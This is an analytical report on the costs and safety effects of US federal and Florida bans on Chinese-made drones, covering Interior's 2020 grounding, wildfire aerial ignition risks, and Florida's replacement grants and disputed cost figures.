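In January 2021, Interior officials criticized the approved drones in an internal memo to the incoming Biden administration. The Financial Times obtained the memo that July. The approved drones were then the first models on the Pentagon's Blue UAS list, designed for short-range Army reconnaissance. Officials wrote that relying on these drones alone reduced Interior's sensor capabilities by 95%, and that the drones would meet only about 20% of its mission requirements, according to a passage quoted by DRONELIFE. The memo also put their price at 8 to 14 times that of the aircraft Interior used to buy, according to DroneDJ (2021).

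Interior repeated the 95% figure and the price claim in its signed March letter, which makes it possible to check them. The approved drones had two fixed sensors, an ordinary camera and a thermal one, while Interior's fleet could carry 37 payloads. Two is about 5% of 37, so the 95% figure counts kinds of sensor, regardless of how often each was used. A bureau that mostly takes photographs would have lost much less than 95% of its work. The 20% figure comes closer to measuring lost missions, but Interior did not repeat it in the letter.

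The letter includes two more direct tests. The Geological Survey flew one Blue UAS model extensively and recommended against buying it, and Interior then cancelled the purchase. From December 2020 to March 2021, Interior asked its bureaus whether a Blue UAS drone would have suited each project that flew under the emergency waiver. The bureaus answered no for all 42 projects, citing inadequate payloads for 31 and cost or availability for the other 11. Emergency projects may need more specialised equipment than routine ones, and the people who judged them had already chosen a different drone.

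The price claim was roughly right. Interior's average drone had cost $2,100, so 8 to 14 times that would be about $17,000 to $29,000. DroneDJ found that approved models sold for $7,800 to $21,000, or about 4 to 10 times the average. The market also changed after the memo. By fiscal 2025, the American-made Skydio X10 accounted for 61% of Interior's drone flights.

### Why permission to buy did not lead to purchases

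Interior relaxed its purchase rules more than once, with little effect at first. In October 2020 it allowed purchases of Blue UAS drones again, according to FedScoop's *Interior resumes buying nonemergency drones, if they're Pentagon-approved*. *Blue small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Acquisition* (Cameron, 2021), a memo from a senior Interior official, then restored the aviation office's authority to arrange the purchases. The four bureaus still bought no drones in fiscal 2021 and only two in 2022. The failed tests and the price are enough to explain why.

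From February 2024, an exemption for wildfire work and search and rescue let Interior buy cheaper, fully noncompliant drones for fires. An Interior official told GAO that the department was reluctant to do so because Congress might later ban their use. At the prices GAO reported, an ignition drone that flies for five years costs about $17,000 a year if it is compliant and about $10,000 a year if it is not. But the noncompliant drone costs more than $17,000 a year if a new law grounds it before it has flown for three years. A buyer who thought a ban within three years was likely would sensibly pay extra for the compliant drone, or wait.

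A Geological Survey official told GAO that its science centres had become less willing to invest in expensive drones, and in staff to fly them, because they might have to shut the programme down again. This reluctance continued after the grounding ended, and a comparison of prices would not include it.

Later events justified the caution. The Department of the Interior's *DOI Use of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2025), a policy in force from January 2025, followed the American Security Drone Act in exempting "the full range" of wildfire work. Three months later, the department's *National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) Compliance to Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS)* (2025), a bulletin to staff, described a narrower exemption, although Congress had not changed the law. Staff could use noncompliant drones when they had no compliant alternative and needed to deploy immediately, and they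 had to justify and report each use. They could not rely on the exemption to buy more such drones for general use. A fire manager who ordered a noncompliant drone in January could have found by April that the department expected it to go unused most of the time.

### Lost pilots, surveys and partners

Drone pilots lose their qualification if they don't practice. Interior requires at least three take-offs and landings with a particular drone in the 90 days before a mission, and at least one flight a year on every model a pilot is approved to fly. During the grounding, pilots could train only for emergencies, and three of the four bureaus told GAO that their numbers of trained pilots fell as a result. The Geological Survey kept its numbers up, partly because Interior expanded its definition of emergency work in March 2021 to include the study of natural hazards such as volcanoes and floods,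 which let the Survey's pilots count hazard training as emergency preparation.

The lost surveys are harder to value. At a wildlife refuge in Wisconsin, the Fish and Wildlife Service had used drones to monitor the lupines that the endangered Karner blue butterfly depends on. After the grounding, two full-time employees did the work on foot for three months. An official estimated that drones would have covered nine times the area.

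Other projects had no affordable substitute for drones. The Park Service stopped surveying sea turtles and lost part of a long-term record on Kemp's ridley, the world's most endangered sea turtle species. The Geological Survey cancelled a study of recreation damage to the cliffs at Harpers Ferry, West Virginia, because only a drone could photograph the whole cliff face. Contracted crewed aircraft cost Interior an average of $2,634 an hour in 2025, and Fish and Wildlife dropped a habitat survey in California because planes would have cost too much.

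Some of this work can resume after a gap of several years, but the turtle counts missed in 2021 cannot be made up. During the grounding, Fish and Wildlife also could not take detailed photographs of its buildings and levees before storms. Officials said this made damage assessments less accurate and repairs slower and more expensive. GAO did not estimate the cost of any of these losses, and it could not tell how many of the cancelled projects would have produced important results.

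The rules also affected work by other agencies and universities. NOAA suspended a survey of seals and sea lions on San Miguel Island, in a California national park, in 2021 and 2022, and resumed it in 2023 after modifying some of its drones to comply. The Fish and Wildlife Service turned down a University of New Mexico project to train software to count waterfowl from drone images because the university's drones did not comply. The State University of New York did not continue a project that monitored wolf dens at Isle Royale National Park in Michigan, probably for the same reason.

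Some of these refusals may have gone further than the rules now require. Interior's 2025 policy lets outside organisations use noncompliant drones on its land, including for academic research, if Interior does not control the flight. NIFC's *Cooperators and Contractors*, guidance from the federal centre that coordinates wildfire response, describes the 2020 order in similar terms. But Interior officials told GAO that the policy barred outsiders from launching or landing noncompliant drones on the department's land. If officials disagreed about what the order allowed, universities would have struggled to know which projects were worth proposing.

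### What was left for the December 2025 ban to stop

When the American Security Drone Act's flying ban took effect, Interior's policy required bureaus to retire noncompliant drones, except those used for fires or search and rescue. The Department of the Interior's *Operational Procedures Memoranda (OPM) Listing and Index of Departmental Manual* (2025) kept the drone policy in force for 2026 without listing it among the updated rules.

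By then few of Interior's flights depended on the old drones. In fiscal 2025 its two DJI models made 683 flights, or 9% of the total. The Solo and the first version of the Anafi, made by the French firm Parrot, made another 224. Interior's 2021 inventory lists both as made in China. Even if all of these drones were noncompliant and none of the flights were exempt, the ban would have stopped only about one flight in nine. The purchase ban and age had already removed most of the old fleet before Congress's deadline, and most of the harm to the bureaus came in the years when they could not replace those drones.

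Interior's published flight counts stop on 30 September 2025, so they cannot show the ban's actual effect. The Department of the Interior (2026) has also issued interim aviation rules while it moves operations to a new U.S. Wildland Fire Service. The move may separate many fire flights from the bureaus that used to report them, which would make bureaus harder to compare.

The department is now making longer commitments. In April 2026 it published its justification for a five-year, noncompetitive purchase agreement with the American maker Freefly, according to Govly's *Sole Source BPA for Freefly Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Accessories* (2026). The agreement covers current and future drones, including the heavy Alta X, Interior's second most flown model in 2025. Interior's drones usually last about five years, so the department seems to expect the ones it buys now to stay legal until they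 wear out.

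## Did grounding drones put people in more danger?

Interior's crews could still fly drones in emergencies during the grounding, so any added danger came mainly from a shortage of drones and pilots. A crew without a drone can skip the task or do it on foot or from a crewed aircraft, and each choice puts different people at risk.

All three happened at Interior, according to officials GAO interviewed. The Fish and Wildlife Service dropped a plan to photograph land burned by the Swan Lake Fire in Alaska because the ground was too hazardous to walk. Dropping that plan put nobody in danger, but cancelling a burn leaves brush that endangers people who live or fight fires there in later years. Without a drone, Park Service staff who inspect decaying historic buildings may have to climb ropes or shaky stairs. The Park Service and the Bureau of Land Management also used helicopters instead of drones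 for some aerial ignition.

It is unclear how often crews faced this choice. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Program 2020 Use Report* lists 1,887 drone flights in support of wildfires and planned burns in fiscal 2020, down from 2,389 the year before. This 21% fall is far smaller than the 64% the department gave the White House in March 2021, so the two figures probably count different things. The order also led Interior to cancel 19 of its 21 basic pilot courses before the pandemic lockdowns began, and only 24 people graduated instead of the expected 248 or so. These figures suggest that existing crews mostly kept flying, but the programme could not grow in a severe fire year.

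### How crews light a fire from the air

Aerial ignition is the task where not having a drone most plausibly puts lives at risk. In a planned burn, crews on the ground first light a small test fire, then burn a strip along the edge of the block to contain the main fire. An aircraft then flies lines over the interior and drops plastic spheres of potassium permanganate. A machine injects each sphere with glycol just before it falls, and the two chemicals react and ignite the vegetation below.

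A helicopter doing this work carries three people: a pilot, a firing boss who directs the pattern and an operator who runs the dispenser. They have to fly low because the wind carries spheres dropped from higher up off target. The U.S. Forest Service's *Sam Houston Helicopter Accident Facilitated Learning Analysis* (2023), which draws on interviews with 36 people, describes a crew working about 120 feet above the ground over 80-foot trees. If the engine fails at that height, the pilot has very little time to react and may have only forest to land on.

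A drone carries the same kind of dispenser while its pilot stands on the ground. The crew still works near a fire, but nobody is aboard if the motor fails. Drones can also work at night and in thick smoke, when flying a helicopter may be impossible. On Colorado's Pine Gulch Fire in 2020, Interior's crews used night flights to light a backing fire ahead of the main one. They made 161 flights and dropped more than 58,000 spheres. Without drones, they might have had no way to light the backing fire from the air on those nights.

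| Method | Where the crew is | Main danger to the crew | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | Three people, about 120 feet up | Engine failure or collision with little time to react | Smoke and darkness |
| Drone | On the ground, usually in sight of the drone | Heat and smoke near the launch site | Small load, so smaller burns |
| On foot | In the burn area with drip torches | Heat, fatigue and closeness to the flames | Steep or overgrown land |

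A helicopter can be a safety measure. A Forest Service review of an earlier fatal crash on a planned burn, quoted by the news site Fire Aviation, found that the agency's southern region uses helicopters mainly to keep ground crews away from hazards. Replacing a drone with a helicopter therefore adds a different kind of risk than replacing it with people on foot, and no official figures compare the two directly.

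### The 2019 helicopter accident in Texas

On 27 March 2019 a pilot and two Forest Service employees were lighting planned burns from a helicopter in the Sam Houston National Forest, north of Houston. They had finished dropping incendiaries and were flying back to the staging area when the engine lost all power. The pilot tried to descend on the unpowered rotor, but the helicopter hit the trees and came to rest on its side. Daniel Laird, who operated the incendiary dispenser, died, and the other two were injured. A GPS tracker on board helped ground crews find the wreck within minutes, and they kept the approaching fire away from it.

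The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* traced the crash to a loose fuel line. About 25 flight hours earlier, mechanics had disconnected the line to empty the tank and weigh the helicopter. They did not secure it properly when they reconnected it, and the required safety wire was missing. A few days before the crash, the pilot saw the fuel-pressure light flicker and reported it. Managers told him to watch for it to happen again.

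The grounding did not cause this accident, which happened seven months before Interior stopped its flights. The Forest Service is also part of the Department of Agriculture, not Interior, and the forest had no drone programme in use at the time. DJI nevertheless cited the crash in a statement against Interior's order, reprinted in *DJI Responds to the Department of Interior Downing Their Drone Fleet* (McNabb, 2020). The company had an obvious interest, but its comparison of drones with helicopters is partly fair, because a mechanic's mistake cannot kill a helicopter crew if a drone of any quality flies in their place.

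Even without a ban, drones would have replaced only part of the helicopter flying because of the scale of the burns. The crew had two blocks to light that day, 2,470 acres in all, and according to the Forest Service's review, drones' small loads limit them to relatively small burns unless crews fly several in turn. Interior's drone crews treated about 15,500 acres across six southeastern states in all of fiscal 2020, while the national forests in Texas alone aim to burn about 135,000 acres a year.

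### How dangerous is the crewed flying?

Four helicopter crashes killed eight people in the Forest Service's southern region over 16 years. One, in 2003, happened during the search for debris from the space shuttle *Columbia*. Over the same period the Forest Service review counted 49 helicopter mishaps on fires nationally, ranging from near misses to a crash that killed nine.

Comparing these counts with drones requires a rate, which can be roughly estimated for Texas. Crews there fly about 200 hours of aerial ignition a year, or 3,200 hours over 16 years at a constant pace. Texas had two of the fatal crashes, not counting the one during the shuttle search. If both happened on ignition work, the rate is about 60 fatal crashes per 100,000 flight hours. But with only two crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to more than 200.

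The U.S. Department of the Interior's overall aviation accident rate fell from 18.87 per 100,000 flight hours in 1975, when it began keeping the figure, to zero in fiscal 2023, according to its *Aviation Safety, Training, Program Evaluations and Quality Management*. These rates include nonfatal accidents and cover all of the department's flying, including routine transport at safe heights. They are a reason to doubt that crewed flying is as dangerous as it once was, but they do not separate out low flights over fires or animals.

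For wildlife surveys, the figure officials quote most is that 66% of Interior's field biologists who died on the job between 1937 and 2000 died in aviation accidents. This figure doesn't measure the risk per flight. Biologists face few other fatal risks at work, so flying could cause most of their deaths even if few flights were fatal. Most of the period also predates modern safety practices. The figure does show that avoiding a flight removes these workers' largest single source of fatal risk.

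### The memo on controlled burns

The Financial Times' *Trump ban on Chinese drone parts risks worsening wildfires* described an internal memo from Interior's aviation office in the summer of 2020. Officials predicted that by the end of the year, the department would have done 28% of the controlled burning it could have done with 17 more drone ignition systems. Interior had planned to buy the systems, but the order stopped the purchase. The officials wrote that crews had either used crewed aircraft instead, putting lives at risk, or not burned at all.

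Futurism and other outlets soon turned this into a claim about all of Interior's planned burns, which is almost certainly wrong. The Park Service alone used planned fire on nearly 207,000 acres in fiscal 2019 (National Park Service, 2020), and 17 drones could not have accounted for most of a programme that size. The 28% makes more sense as a share of the burning that drones could have done.

On that reading, if the 15,500 acres that drones treated in the Southeast were 28% of what was possible there, roughly 40,000 more acres could have been burned. The national loss would be larger because this estimate leaves out the West, but 40,000 acres is under 3% of the land Interior treated that year by all methods.

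Interior's totals do not show a collapse either. The department treated 1.5 million acres in fiscal 2020, its highest figure in ten years (Bureau of Land Management, *Trump Administration reduces wildfire risk by record 5.4 million acres*), up from about 1.4 million the year before (U.S. Department of the Interior, *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2019*). But both totals include land that crews cleared with machines or herbicides, so burning could have fallen even as the totals rose. The Park Service, which relies mostly on fire, went from 230,308 acres to nearly 200,000 (National Park Service, *NPS Reduces Wildfire Risk Across Record 5.4 Million Acres*, 2020). The pandemic could explain that drop as easily as the missing drones could.

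Mark Bathrick, who ran the office behind the memo, was more positive in public a few months later. In HAI's *Mark Bathrick, Director, Office of Aviation Services, US Department of the Interior* (2020), an interview with a helicopter trade association, he said the department was ahead of its ten-year average for treated land. He also reported 903 drone flights for aerial ignition that year, so drone burning continued on a substantial scale. Neither statement contradicts the memo outright, and Bathrick was speaking for a department that had to defend the order.

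The cancelled purchase and the shift to helicopters are well supported, since officials told GAO the same thing four years later. The 28% is a forecast from the office that wanted the drones, and the Financial Times did not report how officials had calculated it. Interior did not dispute the number in its reply to the newspaper, but cited national security concerns raised with officials in classified briefings.

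In an October 2019 briefing document described by Al Jazeera's *Revealed*, fire staff told Interior's leaders they were concerned that a halt to purchases and training would harm preparations for the 2020 fire year. Bernhardt, by then out of office, told Al Jazeera that the emergency exemption and the approval process had addressed those concerns. The exemption did keep existing drones flying, but the assistant secretary whose permission buyers needed had approved no purchases by the time the memo leaked.

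### Search and rescue

Drones can help searchers cover ground quickly and find people by their body heat. Interior exempted rescue flights from its grounding, but the Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service told GAO that their shrinking fleets kept them from expanding search and rescue as planned.

The agencies' evidence that drones help consists of individual cases. During the 2018 eruption of Kilauea in Hawaii, Interior's drone crews prompted the evacuation of a neighbourhood in the path of fast-moving lava, then helped rescuers reach a stranded resident. The Park Service has also used a drone to look for an injured person after a road accident in Pennsylvania. These cases show that drones can help, but not how often searchers would have succeeded without them. Drone makers, including DJI, publish their own tallies of rescues, which have the same weakness, and the companies have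 an incentive to report as many as possible. To estimate how many deaths a ban causes, researchers would need to compare similar searches with and without drones, and count the searches that went without one because of the rules.

### Has anyone been hurt because of a ban?

Neither GAO nor Interior, in its report on 2020, documents any death or injury caused by Interior's grounding of drones. The Financial Times reported none from the memo. DJI, a drone vendor, warned in January 2020 that lives might be lost, but this was a forecast.

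This absence is weak evidence of safety, because the expected number of deaths is small even if the risk is real. Suppose the grounding had moved 200 hours of ignition flying a year from drones to helicopters, the amount flown for the national forests in Texas. At the high Texas rate, three years of this would produce about 0.4 fatal crashes, and the chance of seeing none would be about two in three. GAO published no count of the helicopter hours that replaced drone flights, so the real number of hours could be well above or below 200 a year.

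Accident reports would also miss the connection. Investigators in Texas asked why the engine stopped. If the same crash had happened on Interior land a year later, they would have reported the same fuel line problem and had no reason to ask whether a drone could have done the job. The harm from a cancelled burn is even harder to trace, since it might appear years later as a fire that spread faster because the burn never happened. In the short run, cancelled burns could have reduced accidents by keeping crews at home.

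The danger has probably shrunk since 2024, because agencies can now buy compliant drones without the propeller faults of the early models. Those faults were serious because the drones carry incendiaries over crews. A working drone removes the need for a helicopter wherever it was made, although police in Florida had trouble with their replacements. Price still limits how many crews have one. The money that would have bought 17 ignition drones in 2019 buys ten at the 2024 price, without adjusting for inflation. The Geological Survey told GAO that the compliant models it was buying still could not do everything the old ones had done to monitor natural hazards such as volcanoes.

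## What did state bans cost police, fire and rescue services?

When the Interior Department stopped its drone flights, it kept an exception for emergencies. Florida made no such exception when it barred its police and fire departments from flying Chinese drones in early 2023, and it offered them no money for replacements until that summer. Opponents of bans have cited Florida ever since, usually saying that $200 million worth of working drones were thrown away and 95% of agencies were harmed, but neither figure measures what they use it to measure. The ban did cost Florida's agencies, but much of that cost came from how the state carried it out, and other states have chosen less expensive approaches.

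### How Florida came to ground its own drones

In 2021 Florida state senator Tom Wright sponsored Senate Bill 44 to give the police more freedom to use drones. The bill also had a security clause, which remains in force in the Florida Legislature's *Searches and seizure using a drone* (2025). It required the state's Department of Management Services to publish a list of approved drone makers by 1 January 2022. From then on, state and local bodies could buy drones only from those makers, and by 1 January 2023 they had to stop flying drones from any other maker.

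According to DroneXL, the department's first list had five makers: Skydio, Parrot, Altavian, Teal Drones and Vantage Robotics. Wright said the state had simply copied the Pentagon's Blue UAS list.

Agencies nominally had a full year to replace their fleets, but many did not use it, partly because they hoped in early 2022 that a new bill would let them apply for waivers. Late amendments ended that hope. On 12 December 2022, less than three weeks before the deadline, the department proposed a new rule that set security requirements and banned drones from any "foreign country of concern", including China. OFFICER Magazine's *Compromised Air Space* reports that the final version took effect on 5 April 2023, and that the state had dropped the short list by then. Agencies therefore knew that DJI drones would be banned, but not which drones they would be allowed to buy. The drone coordinator at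 the Broward County Sheriff's Office said he had been asking his commanders not to buy anything yet.

Wright blamed the department for holding public workshops without a draft to discuss. Pedro Allende, its secretary since July 2022, answered that it was carrying out Wright's own law, which had set the deadline. Both have a point, since the statute let the department choose the makers but set a deadline that nobody could have met without scrapping drones early or adding an exemption. The statute has no exemption for searches or emergencies.

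### What officers told the Senate

The best-known complaints come from a Florida Senate committee hearing on 14 March 2023. DroneXL (2023) published a video and a cleaned-up transcript. Wright chaired the hearing and was already promoting a bill to delay the ban, and the officers who testified supported him. Agencies that had switched without trouble had little reason to travel to Tallahassee. The testimony is good evidence that some agencies had serious problems, but not of how common those problems were.

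Sergeant David Cruz of the Orlando police said that his unit flew DJI drones for five years without losing one, then lost five drones from two approved makers in about a year and a half. The makers repaired them under warranty. He gave no flight counts, and a unit that flies more will crash more. If all the drones had been equally reliable and the unit had flown equally often throughout, the chance of all five losses falling in the later period would be less than 1 in 1,000. If it had flown three times as often in the later period, the chance would be about 1 in 40. The approved drones were probably less reliable, but some of the pilots were also new, as the unit had trained six patrol officers to fly in 2022.

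Colonel Robert Allen of the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office said his office used to fly more than 100 drone missions a month but had flown five in the roughly ten weeks since the start of January. Many of the missions were searches for lost children or people with Alzheimer's disease, and Allen said helicopters took too long to launch for these searches. He also said that within a week or two of the office buying an approved drone made by Ascent, a spare battery caught fire on the floor of a pilot's car while it was neither plugged in nor attached to the drone.

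Before the ban, the Collier County Sheriff's Office sent drones from a rooftop to emergency calls, with a response time of 92 seconds in the area they covered. The office grounded 31 drones and bought three approved ones in early 2023. Sergeant Megan Ketchinoff said that the new drones could not safely fly at night because of their infrared cameras, and that the county had no non-DJI drone that could fly inside a building. Her complaint was about those three aircraft, so it is weak evidence about later American models.

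Losing drones affected some agencies more than others. Broward had all 63 of its drones in a closet, but its helicopters could reach any part of the county in ten minutes. Helicopter crews had to choose between calls more often, the coordinator said, but a rural county without aircraft would have had nothing to send.

Some agencies lost nothing because they did not use Chinese drones. These included the St. Petersburg police and the Pasco County Sheriff's Office, according to the Miami Herald's *Florida police aren't happy that DeSantis administration rule grounds popular drones*. Skydio pointed to Pasco and the Florida Highway Patrol as mature drone programmes. These agencies are evidence that a Florida police force could run drones without DJI in 2023, at least if it had chosen to do so in its own time.

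### How the state and the makers replied

Allende did not dispute the crashes. He argued that Florida is a "high-value target" with about 20 major military installations and many defence contractors, and that several federal departments had already judged DJI's drones too risky. When Wright asked for proof that the drones send data to China, Allende had none of his own. He agreed with a senator that the approved drones were less advanced, but expected the new standard to attract more makers, which would lower prices and improve features.

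He also held up a leaflet he had received that day about a Skydio trade-in offer. Wright replied that he had a quote showing that Skydio's price had risen by $7,000 a drone since 1 January, and Senator Jason Pizzo accused Allende of "pimping for a vendor". If the quote was typical, the ban gave approved makers some power over prices, at least for a while, because their customers could no longer buy from DJI. But a single quote, which Wright described but did not publish, is thin evidence.

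In its statement to OFFICER Magazine, Skydio praised Florida's security standard and offered public safety agencies fair market value for the drones they replaced. The passages the magazine quotes do not address crashes or night flying. An executive at Teledyne FLIR, another American maker, said his company's SIRAS drone addresses security concerns by storing its pictures on a memory card and never connecting to the internet. He added that officers rarely tell him they fear China, but they want to be able to prove in court that nobody has tampered with the footage. DJI's head of global policy told the magazine that Florida had acted on "politics rather than public safety".

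### Where the $200 million figure comes from

Wright gave the $200 million figure at the hearing, calling it "my estimation" without explaining how he had reached it. He first presented it as the value of the DJI drones that agencies would have to throw away, and later as what Florida had spent on drones that it could not modify. Later reports also used the figure for different quantities, which can't all equal $200 million. In May 2023, DroneXL (2023) reported that "at least" $200 million had been spent. By 2025 the same site wrote that Florida had "destroyed" $200 million worth of drones, while DroneDJ's *The devastating real-world impact of a DJI drone ban* (2025) gave $200 million as the cost of grounding and replacing them.

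The agencies' own inventories provide a test. The table draws on the hearing, the Miami Herald, DroneXL's 2025 article and local records.

| Agency | Drones grounded | Reported value | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broward County Sheriff | 63 | $300,000 | Three on the way in March 2023 |
| Miami-Dade Fire Rescue | 41 | Over $200,000 | Up to $50,000 sought for two in 2024 |
| Lee County Sheriff | 38 | – | $150,000 requested |
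| Collier County Sheriff | 31 | Over $500,000, with accessories and upkeep | Three bought by March 2023 |
| Orange County Sheriff | 19 | – | 18 Skydio drones |
| Manatee County | 16 | – | New purchases through 2026 |
| Hillsborough County Sheriff | 15 | – | – |
| State fire and explosives investigators | 12 | – | Estimated at $200,000 to $250,000 |
| Tampa police | 7 | – | – |
| Lakeland police | 5 | – | Five for $125,000 in 2025 |

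The three agencies that put a value on their fleets together had 135 drones worth about $1 million, or roughly $7,400 each. At that price, $200 million would buy about 27,000 drones, more than 400 times Broward's fleet, the largest in the table. Even at Collier's much higher average price, it would buy more than 12,000. Local 10's *Florida's ban of Chinese drones leaves local fire, police scrambling* (2023) put the number grounded across the state in the hundreds.

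Another estimate came from opponents of the ban. *Florida's Approved Drone Manufacturers List* (Todd, April 2022) used a survey of 60 government drone operators to estimate that they had invested "at least $5.5 million". The wording doesn't make clear whether this is a total or an average per agency. An average that high would be hard to believe, since Broward's 63 drones were worth $300,000. If it is the total, the operators had spent an average of about $92,000 each, and Florida would have needed over 2,000 such operators to reach $200 million.

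Wright's $200 million figure may also include pilots' training, software and aircraft replaced over the years, or he may have repeated someone else's guess. The records don't support that figure as the value of the drones that Florida grounded.

The replacement drones were expensive. The state's fire investigators expected to pay $17,000 to $21,000 apiece. Seminole County's fire department paid $10,000 to $15,000 for each one, compared with about $2,500 for the DJI equivalent, according to DroneXL. Some replacements also carry yearly fees. The same article lists two Skydio subscriptions, at $1,499 and $2,999 a year, for functions it says DJI includes in the price. A department that bought both for five years would pay about $22,500.

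Testimony can overstate the cost of replacing drones. An Orange County lieutenant told senators that replacing his agency's fleet would cost "several million dollars". The agency had grounded 19 drones, which would cost $475,000 to replace at $25,000 each. DroneXL estimates that the 18 Skydios the agency eventually bought cost $200,000 to $450,000. The lieutenant may have had a larger programme in mind.

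### The replacement grant and who it left out

In 2023 Florida's legislature set aside about $25 million to help agencies replace their drones. Under the Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *FY23-24 Drone Replacement Program*, only police agencies could apply, and they had to hand over their old drones. The state paid them based on each drone's purchase price and the hours it had flown, so a department with a well-used $5,000 drone would receive less than $5,000 towards a replacement that might cost $20,000.

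The following year, the Florida Legislature's *Ch. 2024-228* (2024) changed the programme's terms, and the department paused the programme while it waited for them. Under the new terms, the state paid the replacement cost, up to $25,000 for each drone an agency surrendered, and topped up earlier awards. Fire departments, ambulance crews and other first responders could now apply. The Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *Drone Replacement Program FAQs* (2024) also let agencies claim for compliant drones they had bought since January 2022, so those that had switched early could still be reimbursed if they had an old drone to surrender.

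The grant did not cover donated drones, which had no invoices, or drones that had reached the end of their life. It also excluded mosquito control districts, universities and county public works departments, which had lost drones too. The mosquito districts use drones to find breeding sites and spray places too dangerous to reach on foot. Their lobbyist told the Senate that many of these drones had been out of use since January, with mosquito season approaching. The University of Florida expected to spend $1 million to $2 million on new drones, though its researchers might get a limited exemption. UF/IFAS, the university's agricultural extension service, says the state allows such exemptions for research under strict oversight.

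The money also came late. The Lakeland police had five Chinese drones, and a City of Lakeland (2025) record describes the drone programme as "grounded" since 2022. The city commission accepted a $125,000 state grant for five American drones only in February 2025, and Moore reported for the local news site LkldNow that the police expected to be flying again within two months. The grant paid to replace the whole fleet, but by then the police had gone more than two years without drones for searches and crash scenes.

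In the third year the state dropped the requirement to surrender a drone and paid for new purchases, still up to $25,000 each. Agencies had claimed all the money by 15 October 2025, according to the Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *FY25-26 Drone Replacement Program (Revised)* (2025). The department's notices do not give the number of drones handed in or the amount each agency received. But more than 500 drones were still in the state's warehouse in November 2025, according to a report on what happened to them. If agencies had received the full $25,000 for each, those drones would account for about $12.5 million, half the grant. Agencies probably handed in more drones than were left in the warehouse, because the department was also allowed to destroy drones as they came in.

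Florida's fund still had money left after two years, even though in the second year it offered up to $25,000 to replace drones that had often cost a fifth of that. Replacing a $200 million fleet would have emptied the fund almost at once. Some of the third year's money probably also went to agencies that were starting or expanding a drone programme, which makes it more a subsidy than a cost of the ban. Including what the universities, counties and excluded departments paid themselves, replacing Florida's grounded drones probably cost tens of millions of dollars.

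Local governments were still paying in 2026. Manatee County has sidelined 16 DJI drones across six departments, along with six cameras that worked only with them, according to Your Observer's *Drone replacement costs add to Manatee County expenses*. Since September 2025 it has spent $216,847 on four new drones to replace another three, and on three cameras. Its yearly insurance bill has risen by about $21,500. Commissioner George Kruse called the ban an unfunded mandate that forced the county to shelve drones "well ahead of their useful life".

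The ban did not cause all of that spending. One of the county's drones is a $54,136 fixed-wing aircraft, and another commissioner asked why staff had not picked a cheaper model from the state's approved list. County officials said the drones pay for themselves because staff can now produce aerial images in a day or two, while contractors used to take a week or more.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

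The claim that 95% of Florida agencies were harmed also comes from Todd's 2022 survey. Todd ran the Airborne International Response Team, a non-profit that promotes drones for emergency work. In the first two weeks of April 2022, the non-profit surveyed 60 government bodies through a Florida coordination group it runs for public safety drone operators. Of these, 58 (97%; the published 95% seems to be an error) said they believed the change in the law would have a negative effect on their programmes "over the foreseeable future". Of those 58, 87% expected the effect to be extremely negative.

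The survey recorded a forecast, made nearly nine months before the deadline and a year before the state began to enforce the rule. The respondents belonged to a network whose organisers opposed the timetable, and the published account doesn't include the number of agencies that did not respond. Todd also had a business interest. He runs a Miami company that flies drones for clients including a state-owned insurer, and he said the rule was "directly impacting" that work, according to DroneXL (2023).

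The answers could still be sincere, since 92% of the operators in the same survey flew DJI drones and nearly all of them could expect to lose aircraft. But DroneDJ wrote in 2025 that "a recent survey" had found that the ban "negatively impacted" 95% of agencies' programmes. The survey could not have measured any impact, because no ban was in force yet. Nobody appears to have asked the same agencies again after April 2023.

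Over 93% of respondents would have supported waivers to keep flying unlisted drones. Todd proposed letting agencies that took steps to protect their data renew their waivers each year until the drones wore out.

### What the state learned from the drones it collected

Florida grounded the drones before it required a security test. Under the grant law, the first two working drones of each model go to the Florida Center for Cybersecurity at the University of South Florida. The centre must find out whether they posed a security concern while agencies were using them, and report to the governor and the leaders of both legislative chambers.

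According to DroneXL, the centre's research director told a television station in November 2023 that the work would take eight months. He also said, before the analysis, that he thought it highly probable the drones were spying. Two years later, DroneXL searched the university's publications, the centre's website and academic journals and found no report. It concluded that the researchers had found nothing, but the work may be unfinished or the report unreleased. The law requires a report only to officials, not to the public.

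The test was also small. The legislature gave the centre $25,000 for analysis, transport and storage, the same amount the state would pay towards one replacement drone. The department told agencies to hand in only the body of the drone and keep the controllers. The audits of DJI's products found that it is mostly the controller and its apps that go online, so the researchers could not study the main online parts of the system unless they obtained controllers elsewhere.

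The law required the department to destroy the surrendered drones. In November 2025, Bloomberg reported that more than 500 were going to the US Special Operations Command in Tampa instead (via The Jerusalem Post, 2025). Some would serve as targets in a shotgun competition and others in later training. The command confirmed that it had received several hundred. An unnamed special operator said the military would first reprogram the drones so that they could not send their location to China.

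DroneXL argues that this proves police could have secured their drones the same way. It weakens the state's case, because reprogramming would have dealt with at least part of the data risk at a fraction of the price of a new aircraft. But drones that soldiers fly briefly and then shoot down don't need to be nearly as secure as drones that officers fly over crime scenes for years. Interior found with DJI's Government Edition that keeping modified software secure through each update took constant work.

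### What other states did differently

Wright's alternative, the Florida Senate's *SB 1514* (2023), would have let agencies keep their drones until July 2026 if they filed a plan for phasing them out. It died in committee on 5 May 2023. Arkansas adopted a similar approach that year and gave its police until 2027.

| State | What the state restricted | Drones already in use | State money for replacements |
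|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Buying from 2022, flying from 2023 | Grounded | About $25 million, from July 2023 |
| Arkansas | Drones from listed foreign makers | May fly until 2027 | None reported |
| Tennessee | Buying drones not on the federal approved list, from July 2023 | The purchase ban does not ground them | None reported |
| Mississippi | Drones from makers outside the United States, from January 2025 | Not clear from published accounts | None reported |

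Suppose a department owns a two-year-old DJI drone that cost $5,000 and has a five-year life, and that a compliant replacement costs $20,000 and lasts as long. Under Florida's rule, the department has to buy the replacement three years early. The old drone would have covered those three years at no extra cost, so the department loses three-fifths of the replacement's price, or $12,000. Arkansas's rule gives the department enough notice to fly the old drone until it wears out, which avoids that loss. For 1,000 such drones, the difference between the two rules is $12 million. Under either rule, however much notice it gets, the department then pays about $3,000 a year more than it would for a DJI drone, for as long as the ban and the price gap last.

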